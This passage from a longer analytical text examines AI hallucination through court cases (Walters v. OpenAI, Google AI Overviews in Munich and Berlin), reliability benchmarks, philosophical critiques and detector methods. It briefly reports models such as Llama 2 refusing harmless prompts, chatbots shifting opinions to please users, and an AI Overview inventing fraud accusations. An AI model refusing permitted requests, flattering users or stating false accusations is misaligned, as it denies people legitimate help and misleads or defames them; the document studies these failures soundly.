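Mark Walters, a US radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI for defamation over a ChatGPT summary. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in an unrelated case, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the lawsuit as apparently the first of its kind. Nobody disputed that the statement was false, but a false statement alone is not enough for defamation under US law.

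In May 2025, a Georgia judge dismissed the claim without a trial, partly because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, as Covington's *Georgia court dismisses defamation suit against AI developer OpenAI* (2025) explains. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that ChatGPT had warned users about inaccurate information and that Riehl admitted he did not believe the accusation.

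The court also considered whether OpenAI was at fault. According to the law professor Eric Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the court rejected the idea that a developer is automatically liable for everything its model hallucinates. He also reads the decision as implying that a developer that takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with "actual malice", which in US defamation law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Such a standard would favor developers, since almost all of them take some steps.

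The facts favoured OpenAI because Riehl, a journalist, could compare the summary with the complaint and did not believe the summary. The decision gives much less guidance on a reader who believes a false accusation and repeats it or rejects a job applicant because of it. A general warning is also not good evidence that readers will be careful, given the doubts about whether such warnings work. If the system had the complaint, a faithfulness check could have caught the error, because the complaint did not accuse Walters of anything.

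### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A German court reached a very different result in 2026. When someone typed a Munich publishing house's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, then answered "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to other companies, accused it of luring customers into subscriptions and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

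The publisher and its subsidiary denied any connection with those companies. In LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court found that none of the linked pages showed a connection. The page cited as the main source was a law firm's warning about someone else. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February 2026, first by email and then through its online form. They reported finding a similar overview on 10 February. Google later showed different text, including a note that the publisher should not be confused with one of the other companies.

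On 28 May, the court ordered Google to stop making eight statements about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the AI had generated a newly worded answer, organised it under new headings and added advice. Above all, the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the search results. The court held Google directly responsible because the company had chosen to offer the feature and controlled its algorithms.

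Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they should not trust AI blindly. The court replied that a statement does not become lawful because readers could disprove it with more research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without opening the article. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link themselves.

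Google also wanted the protection that German law gives ordinary search engines, which usually have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, but the court refused. A search engine cannot easily investigate what strangers publish, but Google could compare its own summary with the pages it was based on. Limiting its duty to obvious violations would also leave victims without a remedy, because they could not sue the linked websites for false claims those sites had never made. The court left open whether the duty to check begins only after a complaint, since Google had received one and still had not made the comparison.

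The outcome differed from *Walters* partly because the claimants sought different remedies. Walters sued for defamation, and the Georgia court considered whether OpenAI was at fault and how one reader had understood the text. The German publishers sought an injunction, which does not require fault, and the Munich court considered how an average user would understand the overview. Because Google both developed and deployed the system, the Munich decision does not settle who would be liable if another company had built its own search product on Google's model.

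The Munich findings are also provisional because they come from an interim injunction. The court accepted the publishers' sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies, and Google offered no specific evidence to the contrary. Google also had the burden of showing that several damaging factual claims were true, such as that the publisher ignored written enquiries, and it failed to do so. These claims were not proved false at a full trial. The court rejected part of the publishers' application and made them pay a fifth of the court costs.

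### Which detector would have worked

The court proposed comparing the overview with its sources, which is a faithfulness test. An entailment model should detect that the law firm's article doesn't mention the publisher. A weak model may miss this, though, because one of the other companies had a name similar to the publisher's online shop.

Sampling several answers and comparing them would probably have missed the main error. The publishers' searches on 20 and 26 January produced differently worded overviews, but both made the false connection. If the system kept retrieving the same misleading article, its answers would have repeated the error consistently.

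A faithfulness test would not have solved everything either, because an overview can match its source exactly and still repeat an unproven accusation. Google cited negative customer reviews and forum posts to support some of the statements, but the court held that anonymous reviews do not establish that an accusation is true. To avoid that problem, a system would also have to judge how reliable its sources are, or attribute the accusation to the reviewers instead of stating it as fact.

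### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich decision, a Berlin court rejected a trademark claim against Google over AI Overviews that mentioned branded perfumes and pointed readers to cheaper imitations. According to *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison of the two decisions by the law firm SKW Schwarz, the court found that Google had not used the brands to advertise its own products. The court also noted that the text stayed close to the search results and that every statement had a supporting link.

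SKW Schwarz is right that the Berlin and Munich decisions can coexist, although The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* (2026) presents them as opposite conclusions. The Berlin overviews were largely faithful to their sources, while the Munich ones added a false connection. The Berlin ruling also concerned trademarks, so it gives little indication of how those judges would have treated an invented accusation of fraud.

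Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) questions the Munich reasoning. The law firm points out that search engines have long used automated processes to rank and organise information, and asks whether writing the result as prose should make it the company's own statement. It warns that broad liability could lead providers to suppress too much, and expects the duty to check an answer after a complaint to matter more in practice than whose statement the answer is. That duty would be much narrower than checking every answer in advance, and a company could meet part of it with existing faithfulness detectors.

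A case brought by a private individual might end differently. The Munich court did not apply the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, because that law protects individuals and both claimants were companies. A person falsely described as a criminal could invoke the GDPR.

Google said it would appeal. According to the Reuters report *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (Foo, 2026), the company describes the case as concerning "specific and narrow errors" and maintains that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate. Even if that is true, overall accuracy would not help the publishers, whose claim concerned what Google had published about them.

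## Reliability as a dimension of ethical evaluation

Researchers who evaluate the ethics of AI systems ask whether users can depend on a model's output. This question is broader than the one before a court, which decides who is responsible for a particular false statement. Researchers usually treat reliability as one dimension of the evaluation, alongside bias, privacy and safety. Their frameworks differ in what they include under reliability, and some of the tests measure something other than how often a model hallucinates.

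### Where frameworks put hallucination

In *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking*, Zhuo, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 305,701 tweets about ChatGPT from December 2022 and grouped the ethical concerns in them under bias, robustness, reliability and toxicity. They define reliability as a model's ability to provide "precise and dependable information". They count outdated information as a reliability failure, whereas Bang and colleagues exclude it from hallucination.

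The study tested ChatGPT's reliability with two multiple-choice tests. ChatGPT answered 61.2% of questions correctly on OpenBookQA, which covers basic science, and 63.2% on TruthfulQA. The older GPT-3 did about as well on OpenBookQA (59.8%) but far worse on TruthfulQA (23.0%). Three of the researchers also judged ChatGPT's free-form answers to 100 TruthfulQA questions and found 24 hallucinations. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 16% and 33%, and some of the verdicts are debatable. One of the 24 seems to be an answer about matadors, which states that the red of the cape "is believed to anger the bull". This is accurate, since many people do believe it, but it misleadingly suggests that red angers bulls.

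*Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides trustworthiness into seven categories, one of which is reliability, and 29 sub-categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of the scheme (2026) describes reliability as "producing correct, truthful, and consistent output" and lists five ways to fail: misinformation, hallucination, inconsistency, miscalibration and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The separate headings are useful because a model can fail in one way and not another. For example, a model that always gives Sydney as Australia's capital is consistent but wrong. *Trustworthy LLMs* reports measurements for eight of the 29 sub-categories. More aligned models generally did better, but the benefit varied between categories.

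*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) puts hallucination under truthfulness instead. It identifies eight aspects of trustworthiness from a review of 500 papers and tests 16 models on six of them. The hallucination part has four tests. In one, the model chooses the true answer to a TruthfulQA question from four or five options. In the other three, the model judges whether a given answer, dialogue reply or summary contains hallucinated information. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models.

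| Test | GPT-4 | ChatGLM2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the true answer | 83.5% | 55.7% | 57.7% |
| Judging answers | 32.0% | 60.0% | 39.0% |
| Judging dialogue replies | 15.0% | 50.0% | 27.0% |
| Judging summaries | 76.0% | 51.0% | 28.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the three judging tests, and none of the 16 models did better than that on dialogue replies. GPT-4 scored 15%, so reversing its verdicts would have made it right 85% of the time, unless it often replied in a form that the scoring didn't recognise. A problem with the prompt, the labels or the scoring seems more likely than a real weakness of that size.

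Sun and colleagues nevertheless treat high accuracy on all four tests as a sign that a model hallucinates less. That inference is weak, because judging a text and writing one are different tasks. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, likewise describes the hallucination score as measuring how well a model detects hallucinated responses. The test closest to an ordinary hallucination rate appears under "misinformation", where the models answered questions from memory. GPT-4 got 60.0% right on HotpotQA and 40.3% on SQuAD 2.0.

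The sycophancy tests have a similar problem. One presents 120 pairs of opposite preferences, such as practical and symbolic gifts, and counts how often the model's opinion changes with the user's. ChatGPT's opinion changed in 25.7% of pairs and Llama 2 7B's in 58.7%. These changes may be flattery, but they are poor evidence about truthfulness because neither preference is the true answer.

The US standards institute NIST gives organisations voluntary guidance on 12 risks in the generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), but it does not score models. One of the risks is confabulation, which NIST defines as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier. NIST links confabulation to four characteristics of trustworthy AI: "valid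 and reliable", safe, fair, and explainable. Explainability is presumably included because a model can invent reasoning or citations that seem to justify its answer.

The word "reliability" has no settled meaning. In early weather forecasting it meant calibration, as *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) points out. *GPTEval* (2023), a survey of tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4, equates reliability with faithful text. *Can We Trust AI Agents?* (2024) uses reliability to define trustworthiness as a whole, but truthfulness is not one of the eight perspectives it lists from earlier work, which include toxicity, privacy and fairness.

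Several newer frameworks follow Sun and colleagues in using "truthfulness" but disagree about what it includes. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) calls sycophancy a new form of hallucination. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) treats sycophancy and hallucination as separate dimensions of truthfulness and claims that there is no systematic method for evaluating sycophancy. That claim is hard to reconcile with the tests just described, even if those tests have faults. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) extends the evaluation to the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, which can also contain hallucinations.

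*TrustLDM* (2026) is a benchmark for diffusion language models, which generate text differently from the models covered so far. It criticises earlier benchmarks for using fixed sets of questions. If those questions leak into the training data, a model can look reliable because it has learned the answers. Developers can also tune a model to do well on the leaderboard.

### The charge of indifference to truth

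These frameworks list hallucination as an ethical problem but say little about why a false answer should be more than a mistake. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, offer one reason. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A speaker who does not care whether a statement is true is bullshitting, in the sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word.
2. A language model cannot care about truth.
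3. Its designers built it to produce text that looks like a statement of fact all the same.
4. What it produces is therefore bullshit.

Hicks and colleagues prefer this description to "lying" or "hallucinating", and they think the choice matters because metaphors guide how policymakers and the public understand a new technology.

The conclusion applies to true answers too. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that bullshit need not be false, but the bullshitter must misrepresent what he is up to. This condition is hard for software to meet, since it seems to require an intention to deceive. According to the summary in beSpacific's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks and colleagues distinguish two ways of being a bullshitter and claim only that models clearly meet at least one. Of the two, indifference to the truth without any intention to deceive is much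 easier to defend.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to Hicks and colleagues, objects that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that is not an agent. It argues that the danger lies in software that simulates expertise without logical grounding. The objection has some force, because a thermometer cannot care about truth either, and we do not call its false readings bullshit. Hicks and colleagues can answer that a thermometer does not write sentences that read like a person's assertions. That answer shifts the blame from the model's attitude to its design, and so to its designers.

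Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, raise a different objection. They accept that the description fits a model with no constraints on its output, but argue that developers give chatbots some orientation towards truth by fine-tuning them partly for accuracy.

If "indifferent" means that the truth makes no difference to what a model writes, the claim can also be tested, and some current models do not fit it. Gemini 4 Carbon usually declines to answer when it does not have the right answer, although this doesn't show that it cares about truth, any more than a successful probe shows that a model has beliefs. The word "bullshit" hides such differences between models. It applies equally to a model that is wrong once in a hundred answers and one that is wrong half the time, so an evaluator can't use it to compare them.

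### Hallucination as a failure of honesty

*HonestLLM* (2024) counts hallucination as a form of dishonesty when a model answers an unfamiliar question incorrectly instead of acknowledging its limits. The implied argument is that an honest speaker admits to not knowing, so a hallucinating model falls short of honesty by failing to do so. This is a weaker accusation than lying because it does not require an intention to deceive.

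The argument is strongest for errors that vary when the same question is repeated. If a model names a different birthplace each time, there is some sign that its answer is unreliable, and it could have indicated uncertainty. The models that Kim and colleagues tested often indicated uncertainty once the prompt allowed it.

Repeated errors are harder to describe as dishonest. A person who sincerely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken when she says so, but not dishonest. A model that assigns Sydney a 97% probability is in a comparable position, at least as far as its output probabilities show. An honesty score that penalised this error would mostly measure knowledge. Scores for calibration and abstention come closer to measuring honesty, because they compare what the model expresses with what it could have known about its chances of being right.

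### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell avoid both accusations by placing the fault with the companies that provide the models. They call the problem "careless speech" and stress that the carelessness lies in design decisions, not in the software, which cannot have intentions.

A text counts as careless speech only if it responds to a prompt that calls for facts, an average user would reasonably take it as factual, and it has at least one of seven deficiencies. Some of these are familiar kinds of hallucination, such as an invented fact or an inaccurate summary of a source. In one example, Bing explained why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted, although he never was. It linked to a newspaper article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump and had apparently mixed up the two men. Other deficiencies can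 occur in an answer that contains no false statement, for instance if it presents a contested question from only one viewpoint or leaves out vital context.

Their case for a legal duty has five main steps:

1. Societies depend on shared, reliable knowledge, so people who contribute to science, education and public debate have a responsibility to tell the truth and to admit uncertainty.
2. Chatbots now contribute to all three, but they tell the truth only incidentally, because they reproduce what is frequent in the training text and what human raters preferred.
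3. Their subtle errors misinform individual users and, over time, wear away shared knowledge. Majority accounts crowd out minority ones, and later models train on the errors of earlier ones.
4. Nobody can hold a model to account, but its provider chooses how it works and how to market it.
5. Existing EU law contains few duties to tell the truth, and those mostly bind particular professions, sectors or public bodies. Providers should therefore have a new duty to minimise careless speech.

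According to a summary from the University of Oxford (2024), the duty would require providers to be open about their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the output. The last requirement would in effect make some form of hallucination detection compulsory.

The claim about shared knowledge is the least secure part of the argument. Wachter and colleagues describe the harm as cumulative and hard to measure, and acknowledge that a full account of it is not yet possible. Their prediction is plausible, but they do not show that the harm has occurred. The definition would also be difficult to enforce. They concede that reasonable observers can disagree about whether an answer is careless, and a regulator would find it much easier to prove that a date is wrong than that an answer lacks vital context.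 A strict duty could also encourage providers to block sensitive questions, and Wachter and colleagues warn that a model that refuses to discuss a genocide helps to erase it from history.

### The case for calling it a product fault

Someone might object that this moral vocabulary is unnecessary. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer may have to pay, but nobody calls the brakes dishonest or asks for a new ethical theory to deal with the failure. On this view, a hallucination is a fault with a measurable frequency, and the remedies are better engineering, clear warnings and liability for damage. Wachter and colleagues themselves accept that existing law addresses acute harms such as defamation and financial loss.

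They reject one version of this view, that hallucination is a temporary defect which more and better data will remove. They argue that nobody has consistently checked the training text for truth, and that fine-tuning tends to favour questions with easily verified answers. To eliminate every falsehood, a provider would need an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge to compare the output with. This shows that errors will remain, but since every product has faults, it does not show that these errors need a special ethical category. Their strongest point against the product view is that it fits poorly when the damage is small for each user and spread over millions, so that nobody has a claim worth bringing.

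The comparison with brakes also fails because a driver soon notices that the brakes have failed, whereas a false answer looks like a true one. Providers know this, and they know roughly how often their models are wrong. A company that markets a model as an authority while knowing that users can't see its errors is open to moral criticism, even if the error itself is only a technical fault. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both hold people responsible rather than software, and they mainly dispute whether providers owe something to the public as well as to the customers they harm.

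### What a reliability score can hide

Common measures of reliability can mislead. As with hallucination rates, counting only errors favours a model that declines nearly every question. Counting only right answers, as Zhuo and colleagues do in their multiple-choice tests, rewards guessing. Sun and colleagues found a milder form of excessive refusal in their safety tests, where models such as Llama 2 sometimes refused harmless prompts.

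An average error rate also hides which users are most affected. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time in English and 30% of the time in Akan, a language spoken in Ghana. If 95% of the test questions are in English and the rest are in Akan, the overall error rate is 6.25%, close to the rate for English alone.

Zhuo and colleagues found signs of a gap between languages in the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. They had it translate sentences into English and scored the translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference translations. French scored 42.6, German 36.8 and Chinese 27.2, while Samoan scored 11.1, Southern Sotho 9.9 and Akan 8.3. These figures measure translation quality in an old model, not how often it hallucinates, but a model that misunderstands a question is unlikely to answer it reliably.

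The language of a question can also change a model's answer. When Zhuo and colleagues asked which country Kunashir Island belongs to, ChatGPT answered Japan in Japanese and Russia in Russian. Only the English answer explained that Russia controls the island and Japan claims it. A reliability test in only one of these languages would have missed the contradiction.

Zhuo and colleagues treat gaps in performance between languages as bias, *Trustworthy LLMs* lists "disparate performance" under fairness, and NIST puts such gaps under harmful bias. All three classifications are defensible, but a company that reads only the reliability score will not see the gaps. NIST warns that people may wrongly trust a system to work equally well for everyone, which can leave the worst-served groups worse off than if they had not used it. Publishing each language's error rate next to the average would make this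 risk visible.

Users may also trust a model more or less than its reliability warrants. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* notes that well-structured reasoning makes an answer look more reliable. It does so even when the reasoning is unsound. Suppose users think a chatbot is right 90% of the time when it is actually right 80% of the time. An update that adds neat explanations raises its accuracy to 82% and users' estimate to 97%. Although the chatbot is now more accurate, users overestimate its accuracy by 15 points instead of 10.

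User questionnaires, such as the System Hallucination Scale, can measure how reliable a model seems to its users. They cannot replace checking the answers, because users can report only the errors they notice. A model that repeats a misconception its users share will get good marks from them. A low score may also reflect an awkward style or a single memorable mistake. Evaluators therefore need both user ratings and a check of the answers, preferably for the same answers.

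Providers' own messages can widen the gap between users' trust in a chatbot and its reliability. Wachter and colleagues collected the descriptions and disclaimers for several chatbots. Microsoft compared the new Bing to having a research assistant at your side, but told users in a disclaimer to double-check the facts. Google offered a button that searches the web for support for Gemini's statements, but warned on its help page that the button might mark a statement as supported by a page that contradicts it. A detector can therefore also create false confidence, especially if users take the absence of a warning as confirmation.

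### What a detector can contribute

The definition of careless speech lists seven deficiencies, which are a convenient test of how much of an ethical evaluation detectors could cover. The table matches each deficiency with the methods described in earlier sections.

| Deficiency | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| False or invented statement | Outside evidence, or repeated samples if the error varies |
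| Sources from a single viewpoint | No hallucination detector |
| Missing context | No hallucination detector |
| No sign of uncertainty | Comparing the wording with token probabilities or semantic entropy |
| No references | A simple search for citations |
| References unrelated to the text | Looking up and reading the cited source |
| Inaccurate summary of a source | An entailment model or groundedness classifier |

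Detectors miss one-sided and incomplete answers because they test the claims an answer makes, and those claims may all be true. SAFE rewards answers that contain more correct facts, but it only counts them, so it would not detect that a list of twenty true statements about a drug leaves out its most dangerous side effect.

The same methods can help detect some of the other failures that *Trustworthy LLMs* lists under reliability. Repeated samples can show inconsistency, and confidence scores combined with an answer key can show miscalibration. Testing for sycophancy requires a different experiment, in which the evaluator asks the same factual question several times and changes only the user's stated opinion.

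A detector can also estimate error rates for groups that would be expensive to study by hand, provided that the evaluator knows how often it is wrong. With recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, as in the earlier formula for precision, and a share *q* of all answers flagged, the hallucination rate is

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The detector from the earlier example has *r* at 80% and *f* at 10%. If it flags 13.5% of the English answers, the estimated hallucination rate is 3.5/70, or 5%. If it flags 24% of the Samoan answers, the estimate is 14/70, or 20%, four times the English rate.

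That comparison assumes the detector works equally well in both languages. If its false-alarm rate in Samoan is actually 20%, the estimate falls to 4/60, or 6.7%, and detector error explains most of the apparent gap. An evaluator needs labelled answers in each language to check the assumption, and these are scarcest for the languages where the problem is likely to be worst.

Even with accurate error rates, an operator still has to decide whether releasing a model is ethical. Suppose a health chatbot is wrong in 2% of its English answers and 8% of its Samoan ones. The operator could release it in both languages, release it only in English, or release it in both and have a nurse check the Samoan answers. The right choice depends on how serious the errors are, what other health advice Samoan speakers can get, and whether they were told about the difference in error rates and had a say in the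 decision.
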